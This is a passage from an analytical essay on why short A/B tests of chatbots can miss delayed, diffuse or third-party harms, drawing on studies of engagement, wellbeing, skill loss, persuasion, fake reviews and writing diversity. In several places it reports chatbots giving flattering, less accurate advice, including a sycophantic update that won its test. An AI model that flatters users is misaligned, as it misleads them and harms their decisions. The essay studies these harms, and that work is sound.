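Many effects fade. People try a feature because it is new and lose interest as they get used to it, which experimenters call a novelty effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper by experimenters from 15 online platforms and several universities, describes a Pinterest test of badges, the small markers that show users something is new. The badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. If a harm fades in the same way, a short test overstates its long-term size, and the company is more cautious than it needs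 to be.

Other effects grow. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, describe the primacy effect, in which a feature's benefits become visible only once people are familiar with it. Harms can build up too, and a short test may then miss them. On social media, a change to the ranking of content can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size τ∞ along a simple exponential curve, then

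τₜ = τ∞ × (1 − 2^(−t/30)),

which gives 15% of the final effect on day 7 and 28% on day 14. Because the sample-size formula squares the effect, detecting this one on day 7 takes about 45 times as many users as detecting it at full size. A team that chose its sample with the final effect in mind will probably find nothing.

If an effect fades or grows after the test ends, the company will have misjudged its size, and if the effect changes sign, the company will have launched a version it should have rejected.

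### Forecasting from the first two weeks

Few companies wait to see the long-term outcome. They predict it from a surrogate, a short-term measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about. The standard method is the surrogate index, which the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed. As Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, it combines old data with a new test:

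1. The company takes past users whom it has followed for long enough to know both their short-term behaviour S and their long-term outcome Y.
2. It fits a function h(S) that predicts Y from S.
3. In the new test, it records S for every user and calculates h(S) without waiting for Y.
4. It subtracts the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treatment group:

τ̂(long-term) = mean of h(Sᵢ) in treatment − mean of h(Sᵢ) in control.

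The result is correct only under two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the version affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. Once you know how a user behaved in the first two weeks, also knowing which version they had should not improve your prediction of their long-term outcome. Formally, Y(1) given S(1) = s must have the same distribution as Y(0) given S(0) = s, where S is the short-term measures, Y is the long-term outcome, and 1 and 0 stand for the new and old versions. The second assumption, comparability, is that the relationship between S and Y in the past data still holds for the people in the new test.

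Suppose a chatbot company wants to predict how many days a week people will use its product in six months. Its past data give the index h(S) = 0.5 + 0.8 × S, where S is the number of days of use in the first week. In the test, control users average 3.00 days and treatment users 3.06. The index therefore averages 2.900 for control users and 2.948 for treatment users, a predicted gain of 0.048 days a week.

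Now suppose that the new model gives more flattering and less accurate advice. Some people act on the advice, find out over the following months that it was bad, and use the chatbot less. At any level of first-week use, the treatment group ends up 0.1 days lower than the old data imply, so the right formula for this group is 0.4 + 0.8 × S, which gives a true average of 2.848 days. The launch therefore reduces use by 0.052 days per user, although the company expected a gain of almost the same size.

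No amount of first-week data would reveal the mistake. The index can even make the forecast look more certain than a direct measurement, because predictions usually vary less from user to user than real outcomes do. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the resulting confidence intervals are often much narrower and don't account for the chance that the assumptions are false.

Comparability fails when the old data no longer describe the present. An index learned from old notification tests can go out of date as notifications change, and it could be badly wrong for a ranking algorithm. A company can also break the relationship between an early measure and a later outcome by exploiting it. Suppose people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so the company starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict activity on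 day 60 the way it used to.

A more basic difficulty for AI models is that the surrogate index, as Huang and colleagues point out, suits treatments that end, such as a job training programme. A new chatbot model stays in place and keeps affecting its users after day 14. Applied to a two-week test, the method estimates the effect of using the new model for two weeks and then going back to the old one. This differs from the effect of a permanent launch, unless further use of the model has no additional effect.

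Statisticians have partial remedies. Huang and colleagues developed a method for treatments that continue, and in two WeChat experiments with more than a million users each, it reduced bias by about 60% compared with simpler ways of extrapolating. Hartog and colleagues predict how a new effect will develop by using past experiments whose effects developed in a similar way. They used 196 long experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. Few platforms have a collection like that, and a company that replaces its models every few months will struggle to build one.

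### The case for short tests

Short tests have a good record on the outcomes that web companies care about. The paper by Sigerson and colleagues grew out of a one-day workshop with 26 experts, most of whom did not think that effects often change sign between the short run and the long run. They also agreed that the public literature probably overstates the problem, because reversals make more interesting stories. Microsoft's experimenters once looked for a test whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, and could not find one. Participants in the workshop also concluded that it is often hard to beat the simplest forecast, which uses the short-term effect on a metric to predict the long-term effect on the same metric.

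The best numbers come from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 treatment groups in total. For each group, it compared a forecast from the first 14 days with the effect Netflix measured over 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

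Much of that agreement comes from changes that did very little. About 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right just as often. The forecasts identified 65% of the versions that were significantly better at two months. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the forecasts, 79% were significantly better. The most reassuring result for safety is that none of the other 21% were significantly worse.

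Even that figure has limits, because the two-month outcome is an average over all 63 days, including the 14 used for the forecast. If a version gained one unit a day for the first two weeks, it would have to lose about 0.29 units a day for the next seven weeks for the average to become negative. A reversal that began in the third month would not appear in the average.

Short tests also let a company try more ideas. Zhang and colleagues calculate that moving from two months to two weeks could raise the number of tests by up to 300%, while a company would need only about 53% more tests to make up for the winners that the forecasts miss. For a business that wants many small improvements, the faster cycle is probably better. The same reasoning doesn't apply to safety, because more useful launches don't make up for one that injures people.

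A longer test also doesn't automatically give a better answer. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) discusses several ways in which long tests at Microsoft can mislead. Websites often recognise users by cookies, so people who delete theirs look like new users and may be put in the other group. Long tests can also suffer from survivorship bias. If a bad version drives people away, the users who remain a year later are the ones who minded it least. Chatbots with user accounts mostly avoid the cookie problem, but they are still subject to survivorship bias.

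### When early results pointed the wrong way

According to the workshop, reversals are more common in games that push players to spend more until they leave, in some pricing tests, and in changes to the quality or relevance of content. The content changes matter most for AI.

Facebook found its example with a holdout, a group that a company treats differently from everyone else for months or years to measure long-term effects. It ranked content for a random group of users with fewer of the terms that push down low-quality posts. The biggest impact came from switching off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", which are sites that exist mainly to show advertising. Sigerson and colleagues list this case with three others:

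| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Most measures of activity up after one month, including a rise of about 0.4% in impressions | Activity down after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and overtaken the holdout after three months |
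| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their queries | Users came back less often |

In all four cases, the lower-quality version scored better at first. A short test would have led Facebook to drop its protection against clickbait and YouTube to keep promoting trashy videos. People seem to respond to poor material straight away but take much longer to lose trust in whoever supplies it.

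Advertising experiments show harm that grows without changing sign. When the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements that listeners heard, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Google ran many long tests of advertising on mobile phones and found that the effects of users learning to respond differently to advertisements were still increasing after many weeks. A company that measured the harm from extra advertising at two weeks, or even at two months, could have badly underestimated it. Researchers also used Pandora's 21-month experiment to check whether observational data could have predicted the result. Many of the methods they tried gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

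### Whether the reassurance carries over to AI

Sigerson and colleagues note that a similar forecasting problem may exist for chatbots, where the change is to the model or its system prompt. But none of their published examples involves one, and there are several reasons to expect that the good record of short tests is less reassuring for chatbots.

The record concerns business outcomes such as daily users, watch time and revenue. It shows that early engagement usually predicts later engagement. The Netflix tests cannot show whether early engagement also predicts later wellbeing or skill, because their results would be the same either way.

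The record also contains few harmful changes. Teams are especially quick to stop a test that is obviously going badly, which is right for the people in it. As a result, most tests that last long enough to check a surrogate involve changes that looked harmless or good. A surrogate may have worked very well for mild improvements without anyone having checked it on a change that hurts users. The Netflix study has the same gap, because it could include only tests that had run for at least 63 days.

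A new model can also be a much bigger change than a new ranking rule. The workshop participants said the simple forecast may perform poorly for new products and radical changes to existing ones. A model update can change the accuracy, tone, length and subject matter of every answer at once, so it's hard to tell which past tests it resembles.

The content-quality cases are probably the closest precedent. Flattery, like clickbait, gets an immediate reaction by sacrificing something the user would care about on reflection, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update won its A/B test. But the comparison may be too optimistic for chatbots. Readers know within seconds that a clickbait article is worthless, yet the damage to Facebook's activity numbers still wasn't visible after a month. Someone who follows bad advice about a marriage may need a year to find out, or may never connect the outcome with the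 advice. Engagement might then never fall, and the change would look like a success even in a two-year holdout.

### Longer studies of users' wellbeing

Researchers have begun to follow AI users for weeks or months and to ask about outcomes that product tests leave out. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports one of the largest of these trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Every group used the chatbot, and participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum.

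Participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as alternative explanations. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. This is the trial's best-known result, but the amount of use wasn't randomised, and lonely people may simply talk to a chatbot for longer. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the two questions that the researchers registered in advance, which were about the mode and the type of conversation.

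On those questions the differences were small. At the same level of daily use, people with either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than text users on a four-point loneliness scale, and the advantages of voice disappeared among heavy users. Comparing people at the same level of use also weakens the randomisation, because the mode affected how long they talked. People spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. A product team would have counted those extra minutes as a success, and the trial can't show whether they did any harm.

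A trial by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford comes closer to showing how an effect develops. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and disclosed things about itself, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

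In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more so. Because of this novelty effect, a test in the first week would have exaggerated how much people liked the warmer model.

Attachment moved in the other direction. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness increased over the month in every group, but faster with the warmer models. Much of the rise came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so it may not reflect steady growth. The month of conversations with a relationship-seeking model also increased people's desire for future AI companionship by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. A single conversation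 had no detectable effect a month later, so an experiment with one session per person would have missed this increase.

The warmer models briefly lifted people's mood after each conversation but did not measurably improve or damage their emotional or social health over the month. People assigned to talk about emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who had discussed politics. By the formula in the first section, an A/B test could detect a difference of that size with about 4,400 users per arm, a small number for a large AI company. But the company would have to run the test for a month and survey people's mental health.

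Other evidence is more reassuring, though weaker. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. If the two groups were equal in size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it is evidence against large harms but could easily have missed small ones.

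Beyond a month or so, the evidence is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, but only 439 of them returned for a second survey about a year later. Using the characters for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users spent less time with other people. The study corrects statistically for the 63% who didn't return, but this can't fully make up for their missing data, and users were not randomly assigned to use the characters for companionship.

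The trials so far do not rule out slow harm or slow benefit to wellbeing. Their clearest finding is that people's reactions in the first session poorly predict their reactions a month later.

### Longer studies of skill

The evidence that AI help can weaken people's skills is stronger, because several randomised trials have found this effect. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The trial assigned whole classrooms to practise mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, with a version designed as a tutor, or with only their notes and textbooks. The tutor version had the solutions and common mistakes in its prompt, and gave hints instead of answers. After each practice period, all the students took an exam without help.

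Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Students with the tutor version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. According to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem.

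The students took the exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the harm arose quickly, but it became visible only when they no longer had the chatbot. In an A/B test, the treatment group keeps the new version throughout, so a company would see only the higher practice scores, even if it ran the test for a year. To find the harm, the company would have to take the tool away for an hour and measure what people can do without it.

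More accurate models may not help much. GPT-4, the model behind both chatbots, answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, and models have improved a great deal since. But Bastani and colleagues examined whether its errors had misled the students. They concluded that the main problem was that students asked for solutions instead of working through the problems themselves, and a more accurate chatbot makes asking for solutions even more tempting.

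*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, found something similar among programmers. In the study, 52 developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic reports that those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. They also had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap in quiz scores was in debugging, which is the skill people need to catch an AI's mistakes.

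How developers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain things, or who made sure they understood the code it wrote, did much better on the quiz than those who had it do the work for them. Developers chose their own approach and each group was tiny, so the better scores may partly reflect the kind of developer who asks questions. But the result fits the Turkish trial, where changing the prompt removed most of the harm.

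Both experiments measured skill within hours. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports the same pattern in trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance at first, but people then did worse on their own and were more likely to give up. The effect can also last. *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which students who had studied with AI help remembered less of the material weeks later.

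In the longest of these trials, more than 200 students in chess clubs trained for three months with an AI tutor that gave automatic tips at important moments. The researchers kept the tutor the same but randomly allowed some students to ask for extra help whenever they wanted, including the best next move. Knowledge at Wharton reports that these students improved by 30%, while those who had only the automatic tips improved by 64%. The difference remained when the researchers tested the students again weeks after the training had ended.

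At first the students asked for extra help sparingly. By the end they asked for the best move every three or four moves, even though they told interviewers they knew it was bad for their chess. A test in the first week would have shown a popular feature used in moderation. If a longer test had tracked only usage, the increase would have been recorded as rising engagement, even though it was part of the harm.

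Losing a skill isn't always a serious harm. Someone who will always have a reliable tool may be right to stop practising, as most people have with long division. The loss matters more for students, who are supposed to be learning, and for anyone whose job is to check the AI's work. An average over all users would mix these groups together.

### Trials that outlast the models they test

AI companies release models faster than researchers can finish longer tests with better measures. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran an eight-week trial with 153 novices to test whether AI helped them carry out laboratory work in biology. One of the researchers, writing for the evaluation group METR, says that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. The trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million. Companies typically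 release a model a few days or weeks after finishing it.

The model can also change during the trial. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of AI's effects on people's performance. One had noticed a model refusing more requests, apparently after an unannounced update. If an update reaches both arms of a trial, or everyone in the treatment arm, at the same time, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches some people before others, the comparison may be biased. Paskov and colleagues note that the risk of such changes grows with the length of the study, so it is greatest in the trials best able to detect delayed harm. The experts suggest that providers guarantee researchers a fixed version of the model until the study ends.

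An AI company controls its own models, so it could avoid unannounced changes by keeping a holdout group on a fixed version. But over a year the other users would move through several new versions, and comparing them with the holdout would measure the combined effect of all the changes. If the result was bad, the company would know that something had gone wrong but not which release to undo. People in the holdout might also try to leave it, as some of Google's engineers did when they noticed that they had the weaker model.

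METR proposes that researchers run in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, each covering several models, instead of trying to run a long trial for every release. They would use the results to check whether the quick tests that companies run on every model correctly predict the direction of longer-term effects. Web companies apply the same logic to surrogates. Sigerson and colleagues say that nobody can validate a surrogate without at least some long experiments, and that even a few are very informative. METR's proposal also depends on the comparability assumption, since a trial of last summer's models is useful only if the link between the quick test and the eventual harm still holds for this winter's models.

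The proposal requires that the company be able to reverse its release decisions to a meaningful degree. METR's example is misuse, where a company that learns of a problem from a later trial can still tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts. If misuse is unlikely in the meantime, a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. Dependence and lost skill fit this condition less well because they build up in ordinary users during those months. Changing the model afterwards does not restore people's skills, and in the chess trial the gap remained weeks after the students stopped using the tutor.

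## Harms spread thinly or falling on people outside the test

Even a test that ran for years would miss some harms. The third premise is that a harm falls on people in the test and is large enough per person to detect. This premise can fail when a harm is small for each user but large in total, such as a slight rise in loneliness among hundreds of millions of people. It can also fail when a harm falls on people who don't use the product, such as those who read what its users write with it.

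### What logs and surveys can detect

If d is the size of an effect in standard deviations (δ/σ), the sample-size rule from the first section becomes

n = 16/d², or equivalently d = 4/√n,

where n is the number of people in each arm. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations takes 160,000 users per arm. In the earlier chatbot example, that is a change of 0.02 days of use a week, or about one day a year. A company with hundreds of millions of users can detect it with a tiny fraction of them, because its servers log every visit.

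To measure beliefs, loneliness or skill, which servers don't log, the company has to survey people or give them a task, and far fewer people take part. Of the 16 trials of AI's effect on human performance that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts, only three had more than 1,000 participants, and the median was 110. The table shows the size of effect each sample can detect with 80% power.

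| Measurement | People per arm | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Logged behaviour, large test | 1,000,000 | 0.004 |
| Logged behaviour, smaller test | 160,000 | 0.01 |
| Survey | 2,000 | 0.09 |
| Median performance trial, split equally | 55 | 0.54 |

A company could therefore measure a tiny change in visits and miss a change in loneliness eight times as large.

The company could also run a bigger survey. If 5% of users reply, inviting 3.2 million people per arm would bring in 160,000 answers, which is feasible for a company with a billion users. But at this scale small biases matter as much as chance, and sending more invitations would not remove them. Suppose the new version leads one in a hundred respondents to ignore the survey, and those people are one standard deviation lonelier than average. Average loneliness among the remaining respondents then falls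 by about 0.01 standard deviations, so the new version appears to help.

### Small shifts in what people believe

Political persuasion is one of the best-measured effects of chatbots on beliefs. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

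The result most relevant to A/B testing is that the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, while the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. An ordinary update can evidently change how much a model shifts people's opinions, and ratings or return visits would not show this change.

In a persuasion experiment, a 3.5-point difference in agreement is easy to detect. If agreement has a standard deviation of 28 points, the difference is 0.125 standard deviations, and detecting it takes 1,024 people per arm. In a product test, most users never discuss politics. If one in fifty does, the average effect falls to 0.07 points and the test needs 2.56 million survey answers per arm. Larsen and colleagues list such dilution among the main reasons online experiments lack power. The company could survey only the users who discussed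 politics, but if the new model also changes who brings politics up, the two groups are no longer comparable.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of everyday use, because researchers told the models to persuade and paid the participants. Changing people's minds may leave them better informed, so it isn't inherently harmful. The risk is that one product nudges a large population in the same direction, or does so with false claims. People who never used the chatbot would also live under the government that voters chose.

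Companies routinely adjust the length and speed of answers, which can affect persuasion too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen and prepared for the issues. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and messages of about 50 words, it became 4.2 points less persuasive and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A company that tests longer answers may therefore also be testing more persuasive ones.

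A company still can't safely assume that a survey of attitudes would reveal changes in what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, although the studies compared only 15 and 8 versions respectively and could have missed a moderate correlation between the two effects.

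An AI can also influence people without holding a conversation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results. Those who saw an AI-generated summary moved towards its position. Even if participants were split into just two equal groups, a study of this size would reliably detect only effects above about 0.13 standard deviations. It would probably miss a slant with a tenth of that effect, but a search engine could show that slant to everyone who looked up the subject.

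### Harm to people who never use the product

Suppose a company tests a new version of an assistant that writes more persuasive reviews, and some users ask it to praise products they have never bought. Those users like the results, so the new version gets better ratings and more return visits.

The harm falls on shoppers who believe the reviews. Many of them have never used the assistant, so the company has no data on them. Others are in the test, but they see the same reviews whichever version they have. If the false reviews cost these shoppers an average of $2 a month, they lose $2 in both arms, and the test shows no difference. A larger or longer test wouldn't detect the loss either. This problem is separate from the bias that arises when users in one arm affect those in the other unequally.

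An experiment on the shoppers themselves can find the harm. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 10,000 people in the UK were asked to choose one of five equally priced products on a site that resembled Amazon. A consumer organisation had rated one of the five "Don't Buy". Inflated star ratings made people 5.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, an increase of 55%, and fake written reviews added about another 6 points. Akesson and colleagues estimate the combined loss at about $0.12 per dollar spent. That estimate applies to a setting where one of five products was bad and heavily promoted, not to online shopping as a whole.

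The fake reviews in that experiment were adapted from ones on Amazon, not written by AI. But AI-written fakes are hard to spot. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people trying to tell them from real reviews were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

A legal case shows how little a developer's own records reveal about such harm. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. In December 2024 the commission banned Rytr from offering a review-writing service, but it reversed the decision a year later, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. One of the commissioners' objections, in *Order Reopening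 and Setting Aside Order*, was that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published the reviews.

That was a legal argument, but the same gap makes the harm hard to estimate. The total is

(false reviews published) × (shoppers who read each one) × (average loss per shopper).

An experiment like the one by Akesson and colleagues helps estimate the last term. The AI company can learn from its logs at most how many reviews its tool wrote, not which ones were false, how many users posted them or who read them.

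### When everyone's writing becomes more alike

AI help with writing may also affect readers, though less dramatically. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five AI ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%, where usefulness included how publishable a story seemed.

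However, the stories in the AI groups were more similar to one another, by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 100-point scale, or about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI. Each writer had a reason to use the tool, but readers of the whole collection got less variety. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave the group worse off.

A metric averaged over individual stories can't record this loss, because variety is a property of the collection. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define diversity as the average dissimilarity of two texts picked at random. If a share x of writers use AI, the two texts are both unaided with probability (1 − x)², both AI-assisted with probability x², and otherwise one of each. The diversity of the pool is therefore

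D(x) = (1 − x)²D_H + 2x(1 − x)D_HA + x²D_A,

where D_H is the average dissimilarity between two unaided texts, D_A between two assisted texts, and D_HA between one of each.

Suppose D_H and D_HA are both 0.60 and D_A is 0.40. If everyone uses AI, diversity falls from 0.60 to 0.40. If 10% do, it falls only to 0.598, one hundredth of the eventual loss, while the average quality of the texts achieves a tenth of its eventual gain. If D_HA is instead 0.65, because assisted texts differ more from unaided ones, diversity rises to 0.607 at 10% adoption before falling to 0.40 at full adoption. Someone who watched the pool during a small test could therefore conclude that the tool adds variety. Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing real texts, and several of their curves peaked at partial adoption.

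Unlike the harm from false reviews, this harm can be detected in an A/B test if the company compares texts within each arm, which measures D_H and D_A directly. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, made this comparison with 200 people writing stories and 400 writing product pitches. Participants with AI could use it however they liked. Their finished texts were significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons.

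Editing made the texts much more varied. The AI's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the finished texts, on measures of meaning and style. In the product-pitch study, paying people for originality also recovered some of the lost variety. Nguyen and colleagues found that variety usually fell less when people wrote the final text themselves, and when the AI drew on several models and personas instead of one.

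The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size varies. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, finds that AI help raised creativity by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered diversity by 0.86. The diversity figure comes from only six experiments with 1,017 participants, and the results varied widely between experiments. These figures don't measure how much readers lose. Similar pitches for a digital camera probably do little damage, but similar research ideas could leave important questions unexplored.

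### Are undetectably small harms too small to matter?

If a harm is too small to detect in any one person, it may seem too small to matter. The sum over a billion users can still be large. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve, and call people severely lonely if they score more than two standard deviations above the average. That describes 2.2750% of people. If a new model makes everyone lonelier by 0.01 standard deviations, the share rises to 2.3295%, and

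1,000,000,000 × (2.3295% − 2.2750%) = 545,000 more severely lonely people.

A survey of 2,000 people per arm would almost certainly miss this. Even if it found no difference at all, its 95% confidence interval would extend 0.062 standard deviations either way. The worse end of that interval corresponds to about 3.6 million more severely lonely people.

The same average of 0.01 standard deviations could also come from one standard deviation of harm to one user in a hundred, which is ten million people if there are a billion users.

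The objection holds for some harms. If a page loads five milliseconds more slowly, a billion daily users lose a total of about 1,400 hours a day, but nobody could have done anything with their five milliseconds. A large total doesn't show that a change did serious harm if the harm is equally tiny for everyone, doesn't build up and doesn't push anyone past a point that matters.

The number of users multiplies the benefits as well as the harms. If the model that makes people slightly lonelier also gives them better medical information, the company has to compare the average harm with the average benefit, and having a billion users doesn't change that comparison. It also doesn't make a suspected harm more likely to be real. Without some reason to expect harm, an undetected effect might just as well be an improvement. But the more users a company has, the more it should be willing to spend to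 find out which it is.

### Evidence from outside the test

The most direct way to study harm to outsiders is to run a second experiment on them. The company could show texts that users wrote with each version to randomly chosen readers, much as Doshi and Hauser did with their 600 raters. This would show whether the new version's reviews mislead people more often, but estimating the total harm would also require knowing how many of those reviews people see in ordinary life.

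Researchers can follow non-users in ordinary life with a panel, surveying the same people repeatedly. They have to measure outcomes such as regretted purchases or trust in reviews, because people often can't tell whether something they read was written by AI. Panels are usually small, and the remaining non-users become less typical as other members start using the product. Researchers also need a comparison group, because a fall in trust could have many causes.

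Researchers can fill some of the gaps with a model of how people behave. *Misinformation and Mistrust* identified Amazon products whose sellers had bought fake reviews, asked shoppers how common they thought such reviews were, and put both into a model of demand. It estimated that fake reviews leave consumers worse off and move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones. The estimate covers people whom no A/B test would include, but it depends on whether the model describes shoppers correctly.

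Comparing a whole population before and after a launch is easy and includes everyone, but many other things happen at the same time, such as rival model releases, elections and holidays. A sudden jump on launch day is fairly convincing evidence of an effect, but a harm that builds up over a year is hard to distinguish from other trends. It is similarly hard to establish cause and effect from large observational studies. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers 41.3 million papers and links the adoption of AI to a 4.63% narrowing of the topics scientists study. No laboratory experiment could match that scale, but scientists who adopt AI may already have been moving towards subjects with plenty of data.

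The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested natural experiments and phased rollouts. A company could launch in randomly chosen regions first and compare everyone there, users or not, with people elsewhere. But the sample size is then the number of regions. With 20 regions in each group, the rule gives 4/√20, so the company could detect only effects of at least about 0.9 times the usual standard deviation between regions. Comparing each region with its own past would help, because much of the variation between regions is stable over time. The comparison also works only if the harm stays in the region where it starts. If shoppers across the country read the same false reviews, they lose money in every region, and the regional comparison misses the harm for the same reason the A/B test does.

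## When one user's version affects other users

Some of the shoppers misled by false reviews may have been in the test themselves, and they lost money because of the version other users had. The fourth premise in the argument from a good result to a safe launch is that a harm does not depend on which version other people have, so it excludes such cases. Statisticians call it interference when one user's outcome depends on other users' versions. Interference can hide most of a harm, exaggerate a benefit or reverse the apparent direction of an effect.

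### The no-interference assumption

*Graph cluster randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) describes a full launch and no launch as two parallel universes. If users don't affect one another, the treatment group acts as it would in a full launch and the control group acts as it would with no launch, so the test samples both universes at once. If users do affect one another, both groups experience a mix of the two conditions that resembles neither universe.

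To state this formally, let z = (z₁, …, zₙ) list every user's version, with 1 for new and 0 for old, and let Yᵢ(z) be user i's outcome under that list. The company wants to know

τ = (1/n) Σ E[Yᵢ(1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, …, 0)].

The no-interference assumption, which is one part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, is that

Yᵢ(z) = Yᵢ(z′) whenever zᵢ = z′ᵢ.

In words, changing other people's versions makes no difference to user i. If that is true, the simpler notation Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) from the first section is enough.

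Interference is easy to confuse with interaction between tests. Large platforms run so many tests that one person may be in hundreds of them at a time, according to Larsen and colleagues. Two changes interact if the effect of one depends on whether the same user also has the other. For example, one test might make a chatbot's answers longer while another shrinks the window they appear in, and only users with both changes would struggle to read them. A company can detect an interaction by comparing users who have neither change, either one, or both. That comparison wouldn't reveal interference, because all of those users are on a platform where only some people have the new version.

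### A harmful change that wins its test

Suppose a company tests a version of its assistant that writes longer, more thorough work emails. A user's outcome is their free time in hours a week:

Yᵢ = a + b·zᵢ + c·sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the share of the user's contacts who have the new version. The new version saves its user an hour of writing, so b = +1. If all of a user's contacts have it, the user spends three more hours reading, so c = −3.

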